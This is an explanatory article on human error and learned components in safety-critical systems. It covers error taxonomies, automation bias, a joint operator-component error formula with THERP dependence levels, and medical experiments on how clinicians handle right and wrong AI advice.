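# Human Error and Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

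## Operators, learned components and kinds of human error

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car, an aircraft, a chemical plant or an infusion pump. Many of these systems now contain a learned component (also called a "learning-enabled component"), a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. It might find pedestrians in a camera image, mark suspicious spots on a scan or set a patient's insulin dose. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises, advises or takes over from the component while it works, such as a driver, clinician, pilot or remote helper.

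Both operators and components make errors. Human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures, covers operator error. Its classic work on automation deals with rule-based machines such as autopilots, process controllers and alarms, whose designers specified their behavior in advance. The vocabulary from that work still applies to learned components, but some of its assumptions do not.

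### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual scheme for classifying human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *State of science*, a 2021 review of the concept of human error, points out that people in safety-critical industries often meet Reason's models early in their training. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) separated failures in carrying out a plan, which include slips and lapses, from mistakes, which are failures in the plan itself. Violations are a separate class because the person breaks a rule on purpose.

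- A slip is an action other than the one the person intended. In interviews for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an experienced nurse described seeing "codeine" on a prescription and giving co-codamol, a different painkiller, because the patient had been on co-codamol until recently and the nurse was busy.
- A lapse is a failure of memory, as when someone takes the money from a cash machine and walks off without the card.
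- A mistake is a wrong plan that the person carries out as intended. A newly qualified nurse in the same interviews had not understood how to space "when required" doses over 24 hours, and thought a patient could have two today and two more tomorrow.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. The operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another against plant procedures, an example that comes from Reason (2000), in *Human error*.

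These types of error call for different remedies. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, training does not eliminate slips and lapses because they happen in familiar tasks that skilled people perform with little conscious attention. Better design can make them rarer. Training does help prevent mistakes, which tend to occur when a task is new or nobody has taught it properly. Violations are usually well meant and often point to an unworkable rule or badly designed equipment, so a manager needs to find out why people break the rule before trying to enforce it.

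In the hospital interviews, 16 of the medication errors were slips or lapses, five were mistakes and one was a violation. This is a small set of events that staff chose to report, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, most of these errors came from people who knew how to do the job. If the same is true of operators who work with learned components, telling them to be careful will not prevent many errors.

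Real errors can be difficult to sort into these categories. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in mmol/l where the device expects mg/dl. The user may not have looked properly, or may not have known that the units differ. Such disputes were one reason the 2015 edition of the international usability standard for medical devices dropped its earlier classification of errors.

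### Use error and causes in the design

Safety engineers, above all in medicine, prefer the term "use error" to "user error". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined use error in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as an act or omission by the user that the manufacturer did not expect and that led to a result the user did not expect. Device failure alone must not have caused the result, and the result must have harmed someone or been capable of doing so. The FDA reissued the document in August 2026 with updated definitions, but the consultancy Research Collective reports that the central framework is intact.

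The definition does not mention carelessness. The International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, *Medical devices* (2020), also counts use errors, along with correct use, as part of "normal use". It reserves "abnormal use" for deliberate acts, such as sabotage or recklessness, that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through the interface. A manufacturer who follows the standard therefore has to treat the wrong-unit entry as a product risk rather than as the customer's fault.

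Reason argues for this way of thinking by contrasting a "person approach" with a "system approach". Under the person approach, an accident happens because somebody was forgetful or negligent, and the response is retraining, discipline or safety posters. The system approach treats errors as consequences of conditions further upstream. In support, Reason notes that the best people often make the worst mistakes and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. In aviation maintenance, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless.

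*System changes to improve patient safety* explains that cash machine customers are more likely to forget their card if the machine returns it after paying out, because they came for the money. Returning the card first removes most of the opportunity for this lapse without making customers any less forgetful. Blaming customers would not change the order of the steps, and *To Err is Human* (2000), a US report on medical error, concludes more generally that if people are blamed and the conditions stay the same, the same error will probably recur.

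Reason calls the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system "active failures". "Latent conditions" are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers have built in, sometimes years earlier, such as an untrustworthy alarm or a chronic shortage of staff. Reason pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when holes in several slices line up. A learned component can be one of these slices and also bring latent conditions with it. For example, a gap in its training data can have no effect until the component encounters a patient or a stretch of road that the data didn't cover.

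Under the system approach, Reason still accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, and he wants organisations to agree on where blame begins. Other researchers find even this too close to the old view. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, has argued since 1983 that "human error" describes an outcome that people judge in hindsight, not a cause.

The FDA's account of hazards is useful for partly automatic equipment. It distinguishes hazards that come from use from those that come from device failure, and it recognises an overlap where both contribute. When a clinician acts on a wrong output from a learned component, the hazard falls in the overlap, because the harm required both the component's error and the clinician's acting on it.

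### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Some errors, such as a nurse's slip with a pump, can happen with or without automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms for discussing errors that come from relying on a machine or refusing to. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

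These words have technical meanings here. Misuse does not mean using a device for a forbidden purpose, and abuse never refers to an operator's actions.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of misuse and disuse. In the misuse case, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the disuse case, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

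Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how common the dangerous condition is. This is a form of abuse, and it can lead operators to disuse the alarm. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangerous conditions and sounds wrongly in 5% of safe ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 cases it will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly 4,995 times, so only about one alarm in 51 is real. An operator who starts to ignore this alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will still miss the real emergencies.

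### The ironies of automation

Fourteen years earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the leftover job tends to be a bad one. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, where designers might regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. This attitude has two ironies: designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

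The operator has to watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies that people are badly placed to do either. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process at that point, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

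Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must respond quickly to an automatic system in trouble doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

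### What changes when the component is learned

Bainbridge had in mind a computer that follows rules. Such a computer can decide faster than any operator can check, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But engineers can check afterwards whether the program followed its rules. For a learned component, they have no complete set of rules to check against. Developers use machine learning largely because nobody can write down, for example, every way a pedestrian may look. They collect examples instead, and training produces a function that fits those examples, sometimes by relying on patterns the developers did not intend it to use.

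Carnegie Mellon University's *Planning for Mistakes*, a 2024 lecture for software engineers, describes cancer-prediction models that relied on the type of scanner used. The hospital used mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so scanner type was a good predictor of illness. A model like this breaks no rule and could do well on test images from the same hospital, but it would be less accurate at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

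A learned component's errors are hard for operators to predict. Unlike a steel axle, which fails with a certain probability, a model fails repeatedly on the same input, and a second, independent model may fail on it too. People's wrong answers are mostly close to the right one, but a model's can be wildly wrong because it may depend on correlations that would never occur to a person. Operators who check the cases they would find hard themselves will therefore often check the wrong ones.

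A learned component may also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but even rule-based controllers did not always do so, since a controller can mask a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Learned components make the problem worse because a wrong label with a 98% confidence score looks the same on the screen as a right one.

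A component can also perform well within its intended operating conditions and badly just outside them, often with no visible sign that it has left them. These conditions are the roads, patients, weather or tasks for which its developers built and tested it. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical autonomous insulin pump that has successfully managed patients with sepsis. It is then used for a patient who needs tighter blood sugar control than usual, and it fails to detect this. Because the pump has worked well before, the clinician is likely to miss the error.

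Updates can have a similar effect, because a change that fixes one mistake may cause others. Regulators may not always see this as a human-factors question. At FDA's July 2026 town hall for manufacturers, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff discussed software that detects gastrointestinal lesions. If a manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users or labelling, the FDA recommends submitting only a high-level summary and a statement that human factors are unaffected. The staff did not say whether the detector was learned, and manufacturers must still manage risk internally. But doctors may know from experience which lesions the old version tends to miss, and the updated version could miss different ones even though the interface looks the same.

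The Carnegie Mellon lecture is teaching material and gives no rates for these failures. A component's developers have to measure how often it fails in these ways.

Much of the classic evidence about operators comes from rule-based automation, and only some of it transfers to learned components. The findings about people probably do. Attention fades when nothing happens, unused skills decay, and people come to rely on a machine that works most of the time, whether it is rule-based or learned. The University of York applies the same concerns to machine learning in clinics, but warns that clinical systems may not be comparable to aircraft or autonomous vehicles.

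Remedies that require people to understand the machine work less well for learned components. Operators can be taught a component's failure modes only if somebody knows them. Bainbridge also recommended that a computer under human supervision make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network. An error rate from a study of cockpit alarms is at best a rough guide to how often a radiologist will err when using a learned detector.

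### How the errors combine

Operator errors and component errors meet along four main routes:

- An operator judges the component's advice wrongly, either accepting a wrong output (often through automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own check) or rejecting a right one.
- An operator who should be supervising stops paying attention because the component seldom fails, and misses the occasion when it does.
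- An operator gives the component wrong information or a wrong command, and the component acts on it.
- Over months or years, people's mistakes enter the data that developers use to train later versions, while operators who leave the work to the component lose the skill they would need to notice.

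## How to calculate the joint reliability of operator and component

An operator who checks a learned component will catch some of its errors but may also overrule some of its correct outputs. We can weigh these two effects with a short formula to work out whether the pair is safer than the component alone.

### The joint error formula

The component's error rate is *e*. The conditional miss rate, *m*, is the chance that the operator misses an error, given that the component has made one. The third quantity, *o*, is the chance that the final decision is wrong although the component was right, usually because the operator overruled it.

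A wrong final decision comes about in one of two ways. The component errs and the operator lets the error through, which happens at the rate *e·m*, or the component is right and the operator spoils its output, which happens at the rate (1 − *e*)·*o*. Both cannot happen in the same case, so the rates add up:

final error rate = *e·m* + (1 − *e*)·*o*

A hypothetical component handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, so *e* is 2%. An operator who misses 10% of these errors lets 20 through. Those are the only errors left if the operator never overturns a correct output, but overturning 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs adds 98 more, for a total of 118. The pair still makes fewer errors than the component alone, although the operator introduced most of the 118.

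The operator reduces total errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This requires *o*, the share of correct outputs they overturn, to be below *e*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the component's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that the operator misses. In the example, the limit is about 1.8%. This limit falls as the component improves. If the component is wrong in only 20 of 10,000 cases, an operator who overturns 1% of correct outputs introduces about 100 errors and can correct at most 20.

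This arithmetic gives every error equal weight, but errors often differ in severity. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan, so an analyst should apply the formula separately to missed dangers and false alarms. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled missed cancers separately for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays, and left false alarms for later work.

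They also showed that the formula can be rearranged as *o* + *e*(*m* − *o*). Improving the component shrinks only the second term, so the probability of failure cannot fall below *o* unless the operator's behaviour changes too. In their illustration, which uses invented figures of a realistic size, 90% of the cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers and 40% of the difficult ones even when the software has marked them. They would therefore miss 16.6% of all cancers even with a flawless tool, compared with 18.9% with the tool as it is.

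In the same illustration, effort to improve the tool does more good on the difficult cancers, even though they are much rarer. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on the easy cancers lowers the overall figure only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those without help. The same cut on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

### When multiplying the error rates goes wrong

Multiplying the component's error rate by the error rate of an operator working alone gives the correct joint error rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that the operator errs just as often on the cases the component gets wrong as on all the others. Both rates are easier to get than *m*. In the 10,000-case example, multiplying them gives 2% × 10% = 0.2%, or 20 errors.

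The same cases are often hard for both the operator and the component. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard and that half of the component's 200 errors fall among them. The operator misses 55% of problems in hard cases and 5% in easy ones, which still averages 10% over all cases. The operator then misses 55 of the component's errors among the hard cases and 5 among the easy ones, for a total of 60 instead of 20. Shared difficulty alone triples the number, because the operator in this example has not seen the component's output or come to trust it.

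Strigini and colleagues express this as a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The chance that both miss is the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance, here 0.2% plus 0.4%, or 0.6%. The covariance can be negative if the component is best at the cases people find hardest, and then both miss less often than the product alone would suggest. A designer might accept a somewhat less accurate component to get a negative covariance.

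Dependence also arises when the operator sees a wrong output and is swayed by it. Both effects appear in a study of 21 endoscopists who judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw the answer of a real AI tool and made a final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts from which the following rates are calculated. The tool was wrong in 27% of judgements and the doctors alone in 23%. Multiplying these rates predicts an error rate of about 6% for the pair, but the actual rate was almost 20%.

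About half of the gap arose because the same cases were hard for both the doctors and the tool, and the rest came from how the doctors used the tool's answers. Before seeing any advice, the doctors were wrong in 48% of the judgements where the tool was wrong and 14% of those where it was right. After seeing the tool's answers, they were wrong in 58% and 5.5% respectively, so *m* was more than twice their ordinary error rate. The doctors and tool together still made fewer errors than either alone, but the improvement was much smaller than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

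*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a benchmark whose creators judged language models unsafe for laboratory work because the models recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues for asking instead how much safer a laboratory becomes when a fallible person has a fallible assistant. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the assistant spots 70%, Radpour calculates that only 6% of hazards escape both. For a tired researcher who spots 50%, the figure is 15%.

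Radpour is right that a tool can be useful without being very accurate. But the 6% in Radpour's table is 20% × 30%, a calculation that assumes independent failures and a researcher who acts on every correct prompt. Suppose instead that the researcher misses 40% of the hazards that the assistant also misses, while still missing 20% overall. Then the researcher and the assistant both miss the same 12% of hazards. If the researcher also dismisses a quarter of the prompts about hazards they had overlooked, the total missed rises to 14%. That is still better than 20%, but the reduction is less than half of the one in Radpour's table. A researcher who stops looking and waits for prompts would miss 30%, which is worse than having no assistant.

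Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure them, but the calculation includes none. Radpour also claims that an advisory tool's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses, because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision, but offers no measurement to support this. The argument shows only that the two fail for different reasons. Both can still miss the same hazard if it is barely visible in a photograph.

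### Human reliability analysis and THERP

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at safety-critical tasks, so that engineers can include these failures in the same risk calculation as broken pumps and valves. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

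An analyst using THERP breaks a job into tasks and gives each one a basic error probability, which is the chance of failure when nothing else has gone wrong. The tasks form a tree whose branches are successes and failures, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path. If failure on one task makes failure on the next more likely, the analyst raises the next task's error probability before multiplying.

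Swain and Guttmann illustrate the need for this with a technician who calibrates three instruments. If the chance of miscalibrating each one is 1 in 100 and the errors are independent, the chance of miscalibrating all three is one in a million. But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three. If it is set up wrongly, which they also put at 1 in 100, every instrument will seem to need adjusting, and the technician may adjust them all without becoming suspicious. With their estimates of how often that happens, the chance of miscalibrating all three is about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

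When an analyst cannot work out the details like this, THERP has five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that takes *N*, the basic probability of the second failure, and gives the probability of that failure once the first has occurred. Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for two human tasks. Using them for a component's error followed by an operator's is an adaptation, in which *N* is the operator's miss rate when working alone and the result is *m*. The table applies the formulas to the 10,000 cases.

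| Dependence | Formula for *m* | *m* when *N* is 10% | Component errors that get through | Total with 98 spoiled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 20 | 118 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 29 | 127 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9% | 46 | 144 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 110 | 208 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 | 298 |

At high dependence, the operator and component together make 208 errors, more than the 200 the component would make alone. The component has not changed, and the operator working alone would still catch 90% of problems.

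The three middle formulas put *m* a twentieth, a seventh or half of the way from *N* to 100%. At high dependence, *m* is therefore at least 50%, however skilled the operator is. Training that cuts the operator's own miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the number of errors that get through from 110 to only 101. Lowering the dependence from high to low, with no extra training, would reduce it to 29.

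The last column of the table keeps *o* at 1% throughout, which may be too pessimistic. An operator who defers to wrong outputs will probably defer to right ones too. One who copied every output would spoil none, so the total at complete dependence would be 200 instead of 298. THERP has matching formulas for a task that follows a success. At high dependence, they halve the error rate on the second task, which would leave 49 spoiled outputs and a total of 159. On that assumption, the operator is worth having, because the component alone would make 200 errors.

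*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), which describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method for dependence, reports that nuclear risk analysts do not currently take this credit. Leaving it out is cautious for a power plant. For an operator and a learned component, however, whether the operator helps depends on the choice between 159 and 208, so someone has to measure *m* and *o* on the same people doing the same task.

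### Pairs compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

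If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the relevant comparison is between the doctor with the component and the doctor alone, which shows whether the component helps. If the component could run unsupervised, the relevant comparison is between the two together and the component alone, which shows whether adding a person lowers the error rate.

The average also combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI system, the pair did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the system alone outperformed people, the pair did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pair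 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. Arithmetic may also contribute, because a more accurate component leaves the operator fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override.

These results are partly out of date because the systems date from 2023 or earlier. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, few of the tasks resembled supervising a car or a chemical plant, and the results varied enormously between experiments. The −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system, but it does show that a person and a system together do not always outperform the better of the two alone.

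A later analysis of the same studies points to a lack of feedback as one reason for the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, the pairs tended to do worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.17). With it, they tended to do slightly better (*g* = 0.12), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI system also explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it).

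None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is a plausible explanation, because people probably cannot learn when to overrule a component if they never find out when it was wrong. Many operators work without quick feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not learn about a missed tumour for months, if ever.

A newer check by Campagner and colleagues used seven clinical datasets, including the endoscopists' 504 clips. Doctors and the AI system together did better than either alone in three of the seven. The doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the system in those three, and the system was more accurate in the other four, which is the same split that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

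They also prove that for a pair to beat the component alone, the operator must correct more errors than they introduce, the same condition that follows from the joint error formula. With the bowel lesions, doctors corrected 1,199 of the tool's errors and replaced 424 of its correct answers with wrong ones. In a study of heart tracings, they corrected 72 errors and introduced 102, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Five of the seven studies, including the one on heart tracings, used simulated AI output, so they are better evidence about how doctors handle advice than about the errors real components make.

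### How well the methods fit learned components

Human reliability analysis has so far adapted only a little to machine-learning components. IDHEAS-DEP treats dependence as a relation between two human failures. The analyst looks for five kinds of link between them: shared functions or systems, shared location, shared personnel, shared procedures, and closeness in time. Under the guidance from Kichline and colleagues, the analyst then works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for example by leaving the crew with a false picture of the plant. A component's wrong output can mislead an operator in the same way, but the guidance does not treat a component's error as a first failure. None of the five links covers whether the operator saw the component's answer before forming a view.

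Research in the field has mostly examined other uses of AI. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI as a means of detecting errors, estimating an operator's fatigue or workload, and assisting the reliability analysis itself. These uses could make operators safer, but they do not provide a value of *m* for an operator checking a learned component. The review also identifies scarce data and reliance on expert judgement as lasting weaknesses of the field.

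The THERP numbers have the same weakness. Swain and Guttmann called their values interim and chose them partly because they gave believable answers. They had tried a logarithmic scale, which made joint failures look implausibly rare, and a scale with steps of a quarter, a half and three quarters, which put low dependence too far from no dependence. They doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have nevertheless used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

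Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated probability of the second failure, given the first, was 20% to 100% of the way from its baseline to certainty. All eight estimates are above THERP's moderate level of dependence, which is 14%. They do not show that THERP is too optimistic, because each rests on only 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures, and the table includes only pairs with at least one double failure.

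For a learned component, engineers can often improve on choosing a dependence level from a table by showing operators a set of cases that includes known component errors and counting how many they miss. However, good components seldom err, so there may be few errors to test with. If a trial contains 20 component errors and the operators miss three, the estimate of *m* is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. That range covers zero, low and moderate dependence.

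Adding more errors to the trial narrows the interval but may change how people behave. Strigini and colleagues note that trials of breast-screening software include a far higher proportion of cancers than the screened population, where it is less than 1%, and that readers may perform differently when cancers are common. They recommend estimating the rates separately for each class of case and then reweighting them to match real use. This corrects for a different mix of cases, but not for an operator who is more alert during a trial than in routine work. A software update can also make an old estimate of *m* useless if the new version errs on different cases.

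Rough probabilities can still support some decisions. Swain and Guttmann recommended theirs for comparing designs and procedures, not for precise prediction. An engineer can repeat the calculation across the plausible range of *m* to see whether the choice between two designs changes. In the 10,000-case example, *m* does not matter if the operator overturns more than 200 of the 9,800 correct outputs, because that adds more errors than perfect checking could remove.

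## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An operator can accept a component's advice when it is wrong, which raises the conditional miss rate, *m*, in the joint error formula, or reject it when it is right, which raises *o*. Most of the experiments come from medicine, especially radiology, because researchers can show many doctors the same image and vary only the advice.

### How an operator judges advice

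Consider a radiologist who reads chest scans with a component that marks suspected blood clots in the lungs. The judgement has four steps, although they overlap in practice:

1. The radiologist looks at the images and the patient's history and forms a view, which may be firm or only a hunch.
2. The component marks a clot or marks nothing. The radiologist decides how much this should count, given how reliable they think the component is on such a scan and how sure they are of their own view.
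3. The radiologist decides whether to check further, for example by going through the images again or asking a colleague. Checking takes time and may not settle the question.
4. The radiologist reports a clot or no clot, weighing the harm of each possible mistake. A missed clot can kill the patient, while a false diagnosis leads to blood-thinning drugs that the patient did not need.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes similar influences: how accurate people think the model is, how accurate they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose.

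A commission error means acting on wrong machine advice. It happens when the operator gives a wrong output more weight than their own evidence in step 2, or skips a check in step 3 that would have exposed the mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This error can begin in step 1, because an operator who expects the component to mark any clot may search an unmarked scan less thoroughly. The medical review *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence.

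An operator who rejects right advice has usually either given the output too little weight in step 2 or decided in step 3 that another warning is not worth checking.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose the operator believes that one output in 50 is wrong and that a two-minute check would expose half of the errors. They would need 100 checks on average, or more than three hours, to catch one error. But if the component is wrong on one output in five for this kind of case, they would need only ten. The operator may not know which kind of case they are looking at. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people also defer to a component more often when its output is harder to check.

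### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

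Radiologists with little experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the very experienced radiologists, but there were only five of them, with more than 15 years of experience on average.

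Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and cannot show how much each changed the readers' accuracy. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by 20.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. The last two columns of the table cover the scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

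| Readers' experience | Breast X-rays rated correctly, right suggestion | Breast X-rays rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each brain-scan percentage covers only 30 readings, but it is better evidence of harm because the same people judged the same scans with and without the marks. The false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers but did not sway the very experienced ones.

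In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tracked how 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, changed their minds. Each person checked three examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21, for injuries to the arm or hand. They answered first from the images alone, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally after seeing its diagnosis and percentage confidence.

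This AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It made one of its errors with 99.3% confidence. Its feedback raised participants' accuracy from 49% to 63% when it was right, while accuracy fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong, a drop that was not statistically significant. Students reported changing their minds after 33% of the AI's diagnoses, and qualified radiographers after 19%.

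Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, so even a poor component seems to have helped. Participants were unusually accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong, which limited the harm from its wrong advice. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the images more than once, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without the AI to rule this out. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so their accuracy in a clinic would probably be higher.

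Researchers have studied omission errors less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them, so their miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. That rise is 45% of the way from 29% to 100%, close to the halfway point that Swain and Guttmann called high dependence.

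Other results are less alarming. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians who saw wrong AI predictions were about as accurate as physicians who saw no predictions. They did much worse on these cases than on those the AI got right, but the cases the AI got wrong may also have been harder for physicians, which could explain the gap without automation bias.

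Doctors also accept wrong outputs in routine practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### A trial with doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Such training might be expected to make operators more careful.

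The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, alongside their usual references. One group of 22 received the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

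The group given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 points after it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 14.4 points before adjustment and 18.3 after.

These gaps are averages over all six cases, but both groups received unchanged advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or 23 points raw and 28 adjusted. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted the model, so some physicians never read the wrong advice.

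In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that it shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reason worse, but that is not automation bias. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap alone cannot show whether it mattered that the information came from a machine.

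To settle this, a study could give a third group the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attribute them to a human specialist. If this group's scores fell just as far, the physicians were responding to bad advice regardless of its source. If its scores fell less, the difference would measure how much extra weight physicians gave to advice from a machine.

A fourth group with no recommendations would show how much of the gap arises because wrong advice harms and how much because right advice helps. Sánchez adds that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

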